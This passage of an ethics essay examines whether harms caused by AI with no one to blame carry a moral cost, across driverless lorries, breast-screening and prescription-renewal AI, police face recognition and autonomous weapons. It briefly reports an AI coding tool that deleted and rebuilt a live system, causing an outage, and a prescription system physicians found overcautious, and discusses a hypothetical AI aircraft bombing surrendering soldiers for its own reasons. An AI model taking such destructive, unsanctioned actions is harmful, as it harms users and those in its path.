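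It is also unclear whom the constraint binds. Perhaps a haulage firm mustn't use lorries for whose decisions nobody is accountable. But a regulator deciding whether to allow them doesn't injure anyone herself, and if she bans them, 40 more people a year will suffer injuries she could have prevented. Philosophers disagree about whether we must stop someone from doing wrong when the wrong would have the best results. If the regulator sees that nobody is to blame for the injuries either fleet causes, and that the driverless fleet injures fewer people, she has a strong case for not banning the lorries.

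### What a possible victim would choose

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism is a way to take individual claims seriously without adding them up. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argued that an act is wrong if any principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. We test a principle by comparing people's objections one at a time. In his best-known example, a technician, Jones, lies in great pain under fallen equipment at a television station, and rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer has an objection as strong as his.

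On this theory, a reason for rejecting a principle has to be somebody's reason, so it isn't enough that a blameless harm makes the world worse. A defender of the intrinsic-cost claim therefore has to restate it as a victim's complaint, such as "I lost my leg, and no accountable person made the decision that led to it". That complaint has to be weighed against the complaint of someone who lost a leg in an accident with an ordinary lorry when a safer kind was available.

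If we compare the two complaints after the accidents, both people have lost a leg, but the victim of the driverless lorry has a further complaint, so hers is a little stronger. If only the strongest individual complaint counts, then, oddly, society should keep human drivers even if 100 people would lose a leg with them and only 18 with driverless lorries. By the same reasoning, it would be better for 100 people to lose a leg and get a sincere letter of apology than for 18 to lose a leg and get none. Scanlon can avoid this conclusion because he allows numbers to matter when people stand to suffer losses of similar seriousness. Losing a leg is similarly serious whether or not there is an accountable decision-maker, so he can favour the option that injures fewer people.

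A more direct solution is to consider what each person could object to before anyone gets hurt. Contractualists such as Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), think this is the right approach for many risks, though Scanlon, in his book, resisted treating people's complaints as weaker merely because the harm was unlikely to happen to them. Suppose every pedestrian has a 100-in-a-million chance of being injured by a human driver in a given year, and would have a 60-in-a-million chance with driverless lorries. Each of them gains by the change unless the lack of an accountable decision-maker would make an injury at least two thirds worse for her.

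This is the same fraction as in the narrow calculation without *w*, but the reasoning is different. The earlier calculation traded one person's loss against another's, which contractualists dislike. Here, each pedestrian weighs her own chance of injury against her own interest in accountability. If she would choose the driverless lorries, it is hard to argue that using them sacrifices her rights to somebody else's convenience.

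She might choose differently in other settings. If she were applying for a small loan, she might prefer a bank manager who can explain a refusal over a program that makes somewhat fewer mistakes. It would be odd to call that irrational, since she could go to another bank if refused, and the conversation may be worth more to her than the lower chance of an error. She might also reasonably prefer human drivers if she didn't believe the safety figures, but her reason would then be doubt about the number of injuries, not a judgement about blame.

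The argument assumes that the risk falls evenly. If the driverless lorries injured fewer people overall but more cyclists, cyclists could object to them even if pedestrians were safer. The early evidence on whether Waymo's taxis put cyclists at greater risk was inconclusive. Teoh and colleagues found only three reportable crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% above that of human drivers, but with so few crashes the true rate could have been anywhere from about 60% lower to more than three times as high. Waymo's later figures, 9 crashes that injured a cyclist where human drivers would have had 65, suggest that the taxis are safer for cyclists too. Any objection from cyclists would be about their risk of injury, and it would be just as strong if an engineer were to blame for every crash.

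Choosing in advance also doesn't cancel what people are owed afterwards. Ronald Dworkin pointed out that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, so a pedestrian who would have chosen the driverless lorries has not agreed to bear the consequences. And the choice between safer machines and accountable drivers leaves out an option she would probably prefer to both, which is for the firm to use the safer lorries and still give victims compensation and answers. Neither compensation nor answers require anyone to be at fault, so she could insist on them without losing any of the extra safety.

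## AI in medicine

Medical researchers can randomly assign patients to care with or without AI, so they can be more confident that AI caused any improvement than researchers can be when they compare driverless taxis with whatever human drivers are on the road. Some patients still come to harm, and whether anyone is blameworthy depends partly on how much the clinician decides. She may make the decision with the software's advice, approve the software's decision, or leave the decision to the software.

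### The Swedish screening trial

The MASAI trial tested AI in Sweden's breast-screening programme on almost 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal in Sweden. In the other group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist then read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of such studies, reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the radiologists' reading by 44.2%.

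The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening doesn't find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, The Lancet, January 2026). That is about 82 women against 93, based on the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

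A difference this small could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show only that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and it narrowly did so, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The evidence on detection is stronger. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear in both groups. The trial did not measure deaths, and some of the extra cancers might never have made anyone ill. But the trial is good evidence that radiologists using this software find more cancers with less work and no more false alarms.

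### Who could be blamed for the missed cancers

About 82 women in the AI group still had a cancer that screening missed, and probably nobody could have caught most of these cancers at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the mammograms of 119 women in a Swiss programme who later had interval cancers. Even in hindsight, they saw nothing abnormal in 69% of them, and they classed the other 31% as potentially missed. If the proportions were the same in MASAI, about 56 of the 82 cancers were invisible and a radiologist might have caught about 26.

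Most of those 26 missed cancers were probably harms for which no one was to blame. A radiologist who knows that a woman developed cancer looks at her mammogram differently from one who reads it among hundreds of others, nearly all of them normal. Some readers may have been careless, but we can't tell from the trial how many. The same is probably true of the cancers missed in the control group, where two people looked at every image.

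The narrow version of the intrinsic-cost claim hardly applies to MASAI, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram and would have been blameworthy for reading it carelessly. But the software did decide who got a second reader. Suppose a woman scored 6, her only radiologist read the image carefully but missed a faint shadow, and a second radiologist would have seen it. No person decided that this woman should have only one reader. The people who run the programme chose the rule, though, and medicine has many such rules. Screening programmes invite only women above a certain age, and we don't think this means no one is accountable for the decision not to screen a younger woman who has cancer.

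The software can also make a careful radiologist look careless. In the Norwegian data behind the study of different software versions, about 45% of the women who later had interval cancers had received the top score of 10, so a lawyer could ask why the radiologist ignored the warning. But the software gives that score to roughly a tenth of all women, while fewer than one woman in 100 in MASAI had a cancer that screening or a doctor found. At least nine in ten top scores are therefore false alarms, and a radiologist who looked carefully and saw nothing had good reason to send the woman home.

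### The radiologist who defers

*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a harder case. A radiologist suspects that a patient's tumour is malignant, but an AI system with a better record than his own is highly confident that it is benign. He has disagreed with it before and been wrong, so he defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies because treatment began too late. Without the system, the radiologist would have trusted his own judgement.

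Lang and colleagues think the radiologist is not to blame for the part of the error that comes from the AI system. The system is a "black box", meaning that not even its programmers can explain how it reaches a particular result, so he couldn't find out why it disagreed with him. Asking another radiologist might not have helped, since she could have made the same human mistakes.

Lang and colleagues argue that black-box AI systems in medicine leave four gaps. Nobody can anticipate which patients the system will get wrong. Nobody can explain to a patient why it reached its result, which may undermine her right to informed consent. It is also unclear who should make up for the harm afterwards and who can stop the same error from happening again. They illustrate the duty to prevent repeated errors with a New York hospital that discharged a 12-year-old boy who died of sepsis soon afterwards.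 The hospital changed its discharge procedure, partly to protect future patients and partly because it owed this to him and his family. Lang and colleagues think nobody can ordinarily make such a change with a black box, because nobody knows what went wrong inside it.

One proposed solution is for several parties to take responsibility voluntarily, each for the part that suits its role. Doctors and hospitals would explain the AI system's use to patients and make amends for harm. Developers would try to anticipate and correct errors. A radiologist might tell a patient's family that he relied on a tool that rarely makes mistakes, that doing so caused grave harm, and that he is sorry. The hospital might help with the family's costs even though it doesn't regard the error as malpractice.

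Lang and colleagues base this on Shlomo Cohen's idea of "forced supererogation". Normally, a person can decline to do something heroic and still act acceptably. In Cohen's cases, every alternative to the heroic act is wrong, although nobody is entitled to blame a person for declining it. Lang and colleagues think that refusing to take responsibility is wrong in this way, because everyone who built, bought or used the system knew that it would sometimes fail without explanation. They concede that not using it would also have been a choice, because it would have left doctors with their own biases and blind spots.

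The proposal divides the work sensibly, and most of it doesn't depend on anyone being at fault. Its weak point is the apology, in which the radiologist says he has "failed" in his duty to ensure the patient's health, although Lang and colleagues think he made the right choice on the evidence. As Kiener's dilemma showed, a person can't become blameworthy by declaring that she is. The radiologist can honestly say that his decision led to the death, that he deeply regrets it and that he will answer the family's questions. If he says it was his fault, he misleads them, and they may resent a man who did nothing wrong.

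The promise to correct errors also has limits. The Norwegian researchers compared an older version of the screening software with a newer one. The share of cancers given the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5% for those that screening had found, but went from 45.0% to 44.5% for interval cancers. So developers can improve a black box without understanding it, which Lang and colleagues also recommend trying, but the improvement may not help patients like the one who was harmed.

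Lang and colleagues describe problems of missing explanations, missing compensation and repeated errors, though they also speak of an "irreducible moral remainder" that someone should take on, which sounds like the intrinsic-cost claim. Their solution deals with these problems without making anyone blameworthy, and they think it makes the use of black-box systems permissible. On the narrow version, there is no cost in this case, because the radiologist made the decision and would have been blameworthy if he had deferred to software he had no reason to trust.

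### Signing off

The second arrangement keeps a clinician's name on each decision but gives the software most of the work. The danger is what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure over which she had little control, which protects the system and the company that built it. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots lost control. The pilots made mistakes, but Elish argued that blaming them hid how unprepared automation had left them to fly in those conditions.

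In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) think that companies often require a human to approve an AI system's actions because this gives the companies a legal defence. They argue that the approval means something only if the person knows why the system proposes the action, has enough time to consider it, and has real power to stop it. A doctor who approves 300 recommendations in an afternoon, with no time to open the patients' records, meets none of these conditions. If one of those recommendations kills someone, the company can say that a qualified doctor approved it.

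In one of Medsker and Virmani's own examples, the nearest human may not be innocent. An Amazon coding tool, asked to fix a defect, deleted and rebuilt a live system and caused a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed user error, because an engineer's permissions were too broad. Medsker and Virmani say that no human could have prevented the failure, but tighter permissions, which they themselves recommend, would have prevented it. Whoever granted the broad permissions, whether the engineer or a manager, may have been careless.

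If it is a moral cost in itself when no one is blameworthy for a harm, a moral crumple zone doesn't remove that cost. It gives people a doctor to blame, but she isn't blameworthy, and blaming her is unjust. Hospitals that worry about harms for which nobody is to blame may still be tempted to put doctors in that position.

In Utah, an AI system called Doctronic renews prescriptions. In the first phase, a physician has to approve each renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the rest, they asked for more information, which a second physician usually thought unnecessary. Physicians thought the system was too cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew.

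These figures suggest that the physicians were really checking, since they queried one case in eleven. But they were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has started an independent review. If a careful physician approves a renewal that harms the patient, she is answerable for it and the company or its insurer may be liable, but nobody is blameworthy. This is much the same as with an ordinary prescription, provided she has time to check the renewal.

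### Renewing a prescription without a doctor

Software can sometimes match clinicians without their help. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish screening study, AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Radiologists also read every mammogram, so no woman's care depended on the software alone.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three phases of decreasing physician review for Utah's pilot. Physicians check the first 250 patients' prescription renewals before the pharmacy receives them. For the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and physicians review them afterwards. After that, physicians review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. The state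 later tightened the first phase by requiring physicians to check 250 renewals for each group of drugs before they stop checking in advance.

Seven months into the partnership, the pilot was still in its first phase. The agreement was due to expire in October 2026 unless the state extended it. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state launched further pilots in the same month, covering acne care, physical therapy after childbirth and prescriptions.

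Suppose the pilot reaches the second phase and a woman asks to renew her prescription for apixaban, a blood thinner on Doctronic's list. The system confirms her identity, asks about side effects and checks her other medicines for interactions. It finds no problems and sends the renewal to the pharmacy. She then has a serious bleed, caused by an interaction that no researcher had yet described. Everyone involved took due care, so nobody is blameworthy.

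It is harder to say who is answerable. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, so "there is an accountable practitioner behind every order". But under the agreement, the state's licensing division will not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber, if she follows the agreement and has no direct contact with the patient. It would be unjust to discipline a doctor for a renewal she never saw. But because she didn't make the decision, she is not an accountable decision-maker in the sense that matters to the narrow version. She can answer for the rules that the system followed, if she helped to write them. The company can answer for the system, and the record it has to keep of every step should make an explanation possible.

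The officials who approved the pilot can also be blameworthy. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had heard about the agreement only after it was made. Perrone reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that eleven board members wanted the state to halt the programme, and that none of the five people overseeing it was a doctor. The state has since set up a working group with the board. If a patient had been harmed because the officials overlooked a danger that any doctor would have pointed out, the harm would not have been blameless.

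Liability is uncertain as well. The agreement leaves a patient's legal remedies intact, and the state requires companies to carry malpractice insurance or cover claims themselves. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, reports that Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, had objected to Doctronic's terms of service because they disclaimed liability for harm. The state now forbids such broad disclaimers. But in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Mello says the courts haven't yet settled whether the company bears the responsibility that a signing doctor would. Malpractice claims also normally succeed only if someone was negligent, so the woman with the bleed may get no money even though she keeps all her rights.

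It is also unknown whether the pilot does enough good to justify any such cost. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a page on the pilot's progress, says that after about three months nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The pilot has no control group, so nobody can yet compare the harms it prevents with the loss of decision-makers. The case for the pilot will be strong if many people in rural Utah would otherwise run out of their heart medicine.

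### Compensation without fault

Some countries pay injured patients without asking who was to blame. New Zealand has compensated people for accidents in this way since 1974, and in return they can't sue for compensatory damages. Since 2005 a patient has generally had to show that treatment caused her injury and that the injury was not an ordinary consequence of the treatment, but not that anyone made a mistake. A separate official, the Health and Disability Commissioner, hears complaints about the quality of care.

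Sweden's patient insurance began in 1975 and is narrower. It pays mainly for injuries that an experienced specialist would have avoided, whether or not the person who treated the patient was at fault. A woman whose cancer was invisible on her mammogram would therefore probably get nothing for the missed diagnosis. The family of the patient whose radiologist deferred to the software would have a better claim, since an experienced specialist who relied on their own judgment would have recommended a biopsy. That claim would weaken if deferring to the software became normal good practice.

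The woman with the bleed might do better in New Zealand than in Utah, because she would not have to show that anyone had been negligent. Bleeding is a known risk of blood thinners, so she would have to show that hers was not an ordinary consequence of taking one, but the unknown interaction might help her do that. Schemes like New Zealand's let us ask whether patients who have money and an explanation still lack something. If the intrinsic-cost claim is true, one might expect them to feel that something is missing when nobody is at fault.

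A 2006 study by Marie Bismark and colleagues came close to testing this. It looked at New Zealand patients who complained to the Commissioner after an injury. About half wanted changes that would protect other patients, and about four in ten wanted better communication, usually an explanation, less often an apology. Few wanted anyone punished. Compensation was available through the separate scheme, so the complaints give a fair idea of what else patients wanted.

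Patients in countries where they have to sue give similar reasons. In *Why do people sue doctors?* (1994), Charles Vincent, Magi Young and Angela Phillips surveyed 227 British patients and relatives who were taking legal action. The respondents wanted to prevent similar incidents, find out what had happened, get compensation, and make staff or hospitals account for what they had done. They found fewer than 15% of the explanations they had received satisfactory. In a 1992 study of 127 Florida families whose babies had died or suffered permanent injuries, Gerald Hickson and colleagues found that 24% had sued because they needed money, 24% because they suspected a cover-up, 20% because they wanted information, and 19% because they wanted revenge or to protect others.

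Only the last figure includes revenge, and it combines revenge with a very different motive. The wish to make staff account for themselves is closer to answerability than to blame, although some people probably want both. But people who sue or complain usually suspect that somebody was at fault, so we can't learn much from these studies about patients who know that nobody was. It would be useful to ask such patients whether they would feel better off if their doctor had been careless, though it seems unlikely that many would say yes.

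A later New Zealand study, published in 2017, suggests that injured patients want more than compensation. Jennifer Moore and Michelle Mello interviewed 62 injured patients, along with hospital administrators and lawyers. Many patients wanted someone to listen to them early on, and they disliked forced or token apologies. Moore and Mello recommend that meetings include the people patients want to meet, such as the clinicians involved in the injury.

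A careful radiologist can meet a patient after an injury, and so can a physician who approved a prescription renewal after reading the record. A patient whose renewal came straight from the software can't meet the person who made the decision, because there isn't one. For some patients this is a loss that money doesn't make up for, but they are missing someone to talk to, not someone to blame. Doctronic's patients can ask for a physician's review at any point before a renewal. Utah could also guarantee them a meeting after an injury with a physician who has gone through the record and can explain what the system did and what the company will change.

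## AI in policing

A patient in Utah who lets software renew her prescription can ask for a physician instead. A woman whom the police arrest because of a face-recognition match hasn't consented to any of it and can't take her case to another police department that works differently. The officers may also use force if she resists.

People have legal rights against the police that a bank's customers don't have against the bank. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, officers must promptly tell an arrested person why she was arrested, in a language she understands, and she can ask a court to decide whether her detention is lawful. If the detention breached the convention's rules, she has a right to compensation. In the United States, officers need probable cause to make an arrest, which is roughly enough evidence to reasonably think that the suspect committed the crime. Whether the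 state has honoured these rights is a separate question from whether any official is blameworthy. Police use of AI might therefore leave people with no one to blame, or it might deprive them of the reasons and the hearing they are entitled to.

### Error rates and thresholds

London's Metropolitan Police use live face recognition. Cameras compare everyone who walks past with a watchlist, and officers nearby decide whether to stop a person who sets off an alert. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests made this way between September 2024 and September 2025. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* puts the rate of false alerts at 0.0003% of more than three million faces, or about ten people. The proportion of alerts that are false matters more to someone an officer stops, and it was at most about 1% if each arrest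 followed a correct alert.

Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The Met said the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. But even if 40% of the people who passed the cameras were Black, about three times the proportion in London as a whole, chance alone would produce eight or more Black people among ten false alerts only about once in 80 times. Chance is therefore a doubtful explanation, though the make-up of the watchlists may partly explain the imbalance.

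The Met has since tried fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. Over six months, more than 470,000 people passed them and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports one false alert. The force plans to put similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. Rail police in London had about the same error rate in their own trial but much less success. They spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026).

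Police can also search old photographs for an unknown suspect. British forces do this about 25,000 times a month with a national database of about 19 million custody pictures, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software. The software gives each possible match a similarity score and shows police only those that reach a threshold, which they can set. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports on 3,914 searches for people who were not among about 180,000 test pictures. At a threshold of 0.8, the software wrongly returned a match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people (9.9% for Black women).

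The software made no false matches at a threshold of 0.9, but it also found fewer of the people who were in the database, putting the right person first in 92% of searches, compared with more than 99% without a threshold. Most of the test pictures were clear, and the real database is about a hundred times larger, so ordinary police searches probably go wrong more often.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered forces to use a higher threshold. Wilding and Boffey found in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the chiefs reversed the order a month later. Forces had complained of losing leads, because the share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

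The reversal had some merit, because an officer can discard a wrong match but can't follow up a right one that she never sees. However, the chiefs knew that the extra wrong matches would fall mainly on women, younger people and ethnic minorities. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. If one happens, the software's bias won't count as unforeseeable. Better software was also available. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), tests of the replacement found settings with no significant difference between groups.

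### The arrest of Kimberlee Williams

The best-documented wrongful arrests based on facial recognition are American. By June 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) knew of 15 people whom police had wrongly arrested after a false match (*Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, 2026). Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020, was the first whose case became public. Yu and Wessler trace almost every step of the case of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*. They work for the ACLU, which has taken up her case, so the police may dispute parts of their account.

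In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated customers at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator emailed a security-camera picture to a list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran it through face-recognition software and replied with Kimberlee Williams's name and photograph. It is hard to find serious fault with the investigation up to this point, because the software is meant to find similar faces, and a similar face is a reasonable place to start.

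The bank's investigator told police in Montgomery County that face-recognition software had identified her, but did not say who had run the search or how. Police in the other two counties heard only that their suspect had been "recognized" as a suspect in the Montgomery case. This was careless at best, because it made one unchecked match look like an identification by a person.

Detectives compared the photographs and thought the faces looked alike, as they were bound to, because the software had picked the woman for the resemblance. But the detectives didn't check whether she had been in Maryland, although she lived in Oklahoma and her social media posts would have shown that she hadn't. They also didn't investigate an unfamiliar name on a fraudulent cheque. These ordinary failures of detective work are the clearest fault in the case.

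According to Yu and Wessler, police then concealed their reliance on the software from the court when they applied for a warrant. The concealment was itself wrong, and it excuses the court unless the court should have asked how detectives had identified a suspect so far away. The security staff at a military base in Oklahoma have a better excuse. They found the warrants during a routine identity check in June 2021, when Williams accompanied her daughter there on a food delivery.

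She spent six months in jail, first in Oklahoma and then in two Maryland counties. Anyone who checked her alibi in that time could have ended the case, though some officials may have assumed others had checked it. After the last charges collapsed, she was on the street in December, halfway across the country from home, with no phone or money.

Several people were at fault for this harm, some much more than others, and if none of them faces any consequences, that is impunity. The false match would not have harmed Williams if a detective had spent an afternoon finding out where she had been.

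Many of the other cases are similar. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant, though the suspect in the picture was not pregnant. New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Tom's Hardware's *Facial recognition is jailing the wrong people* reports that in at least five of seven cases, police had received explicit warnings that a match was not probable cause.

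Photo line-ups can divide the blame among more people, leaving each with less. In at least seven cases, police put the photograph of a person matched by facial recognition software in a line-up, where it naturally looked more like the suspect than the others did. A witness who picks that photograph isn't to blame. A detective might once have been excused for not knowing that the software had made the line-up unreliable, but that excuse has weakened with each case reported in the newspapers.

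American law can also protect officials who were at fault, because qualified immunity spares them from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes a Kentucky case in which a federal judge refused a detective this protection, at least for now. The detective had allegedly arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud solely because of a face recognition match, although his department's policy treated matches only as leads. The judge held that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing.

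Police can arrest an innocent person without anyone being to blame. Suppose face recognition software matches a man's face, a witness who knows nothing of the match identifies him, and his phone was near the bank because he works next door. Officers would be right to arrest him. Police made similar arrests long before face recognition, relying on honest but mistaken witnesses. The broad version of the intrinsic-cost claim implies that the lack of anyone to blame makes his arrest worse in one respect than Kimberlee Williams's, but he would be unlikely to think so. He has a stronger complaint about the lack of guaranteed compensation, since the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees it only for detention that breaks its rules, and his did not.

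### Scores for patrols and bail

Police and courts also use software to predict crime. Some programs estimate where burglaries are likely, so that commanders can send patrols there. Others estimate how likely a defendant is to miss her court date or commit a crime if a judge releases her before trial.

The case for these scores is strongest where human decisions are biased. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), the economists David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull studied judges in New York City, who released white defendants more often than Black ones. They attributed about two thirds of the gap to judges treating defendants of equal risk differently. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that a program could have reduced the city's missed court dates by up to a quarter without jailing more people, or cut the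 number of people jailed by about two fifths with no more missed dates. Either way, it could also have reduced racial disparities.

These estimates assume that judges follow a good program, and in practice judges often don't. Kentucky made risk scores compulsory in bail decisions in 2011. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that judges released slightly more defendants at first but returned to their old habits within a few years. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who could override a program's recommendation, and found that 90% of them did worse than the program when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better.

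A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, gives reason to doubt the programs themselves. A judge saw risk scores in a random selection of almost 1,900 cases. Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2025) found in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that the scores didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions about cash bail. Following the scores alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge made. One county can't settle the matter, but this trial tested a program in real use, whereas the New York figures came from a simulation.

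A score can also reproduce the bias it was meant to remove. Susienka discusses COMPAS, a program some American states have used to predict reoffending. It wrongly labelled Black people as high-risk more often than white people, and white people as low-risk more often than Black people. Its owner rejects much of this criticism, and part of the dispute is about what fairness means.

The evidence on patrols is also mixed. Developers of a program called PredPol ran a trial with the Los Angeles police and found that crime fell by an average of 7.4% where officers patrolled the areas it selected. In 2023 journalists at The Markup checked more than 23,000 of the program's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type. Patrols can also distort the data. If officers look for drugs mainly in one neighbourhood, they will record more drug offences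 there, and a program that learns from those records will send them back.

A wrong risk score is harder to expose than a wrong face match. Kimberlee Williams could show that she had been in Oklahoma. A defendant whom a judge keeps in jail because of a high score can't show that she would have committed no crime if released. If 30% of people with her score commit a crime when released, 70% don't, and nobody can tell which group she would have belonged to. The judge may have weighed the evidence properly, so many such detentions are probably blameless harms. The same was true when judges relied only on their own impressions, but it was then much harder to estimate how often they were wrong.

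A defendant is entitled to know why a 30% risk is high enough to jail a person who has not been convicted, even if she may not need someone to blame. As Susienka points out, people choose a program's cut-offs and decide which errors are acceptable. Those choices belong to legislators or courts, who can defend them in public even if they chose carefully and are not to blame. If they let a company choose the cut-off and keep it secret, the defendant loses an explanation that someone could have given her.

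### Keeping answers without blame

Several of the failures in Britain were failures of answerability that had nothing to do with a shortage of people to blame. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the national database's bias more than a year after police chiefs did, and called this "disappointing" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). When Wilding and Boffey asked which threshold forces were using, the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say. Officials could have told the regulator about the bias and published the threshold without deciding whether anyone was at fault.

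Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, says that after a false alert from live face recognition in London, officers detained him for 30 minutes until he proved his identity. He and others challenged the Metropolitan Police's policy on the technology in court. The force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports that the court found the policy lawful. Thompson lost, but the force had to justify its policy to a judge, who could have ruled against it without finding any officer blameworthy.

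Answerability does depend on blame in one way. If detectives could leave face recognition out of a warrant application without risking their careers, courts would hear about it less often, so there must be officers who would be blameworthy if they concealed something. Such an officer is close to the accountable decision-maker in the narrow version of the claim, but the reason for wanting one here is mostly practical, because she can explain the arrest, correct it and order the suspect's release. Susienka also defends a right to a human decision, but the loss of dignity would occur even if software jailed a defendant correctly, so it doesn't come from having nobody to blame for a harm.

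Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act tries to guarantee human involvement in the use of "high-risk" systems, which include many that police use. Providers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for a tendency to trust them too much, override them and stop them. When a system identifies people at a distance by their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Governments can exempt police from this rule where national or EU law treats it as disproportionate.

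Article 14 was due to apply to these systems from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone it until 2 December 2027. On that timetable, police forces don't yet have to comply. Some of the Act's bans already apply, including one on using only profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime.

The two-person rule might not have helped Kimberlee Williams. Detectives in more than one county looked at her photograph and agreed that she resembled the suspect. They were checking the same resemblance that had led the software to pick her, so a second opinion added very little. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect of them. He also thinks the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed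 tools and avoid accountability for them.

The conditions for meaningful approval in Medsker and Virmani's 2026 paper support a similar conclusion about responsibility. An officer who has ten seconds to confirm a match may satisfy a rule about human oversight without being meaningfully accountable for the decision. His approval does not help the person he arrests. The senior officers who gave him ten seconds may be blameworthy, but a rule that requires only a human at the last step won't identify them.

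When Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit in 2024, it barred its officers from seeking an arrest warrant based only on a face-recognition lead and a photo line-up. Indiana has put a similar protection into law. Under such a rule, a detective has to find other evidence, such as proof that the suspect was in the state where the crime happened, which the suspect and her lawyer can then examine. Kimberlee Williams has asked for something similar. The ACLU of Maryland wants the police there to make amends to her and take serious steps to prevent the same thing from happening to anyone else.

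## AI in war

Kimberlee Williams survived her arrest and can ask the police to make amends, but people whom an army kills by mistake can't. Their relatives often live in a different country from the officers who ordered the attack. The law also allows soldiers to shoot enemy soldiers who have done nothing wrong, and to kill some civilians as a side effect of attacking a military target. So relatives may want to know who will answer for a death even when nobody has broken a rule.

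### The surrendering soldiers

In 2007 Sparrow considered who would answer if a machine did the killing. In the example that Kneer and Christen later adapted for their survey, an aircraft controlled by AI bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made it clear that they want to surrender. Sparrow stipulates that nothing malfunctions. The machine has full knowledge of the situation and has reasons for the attack, such as the cost of guarding prisoners, or revenge for robots that the enemy destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow argues as follows:

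1. An army may use a weapon only if there is typically someone whom it is fair to hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. It isn't fair to hold the programmers responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous weapon does.
3. It isn't fair to hold the officer who sent it responsible.
4. It makes no sense to hold the machine responsible.
5. There is nobody else, so an army may not use such a weapon.

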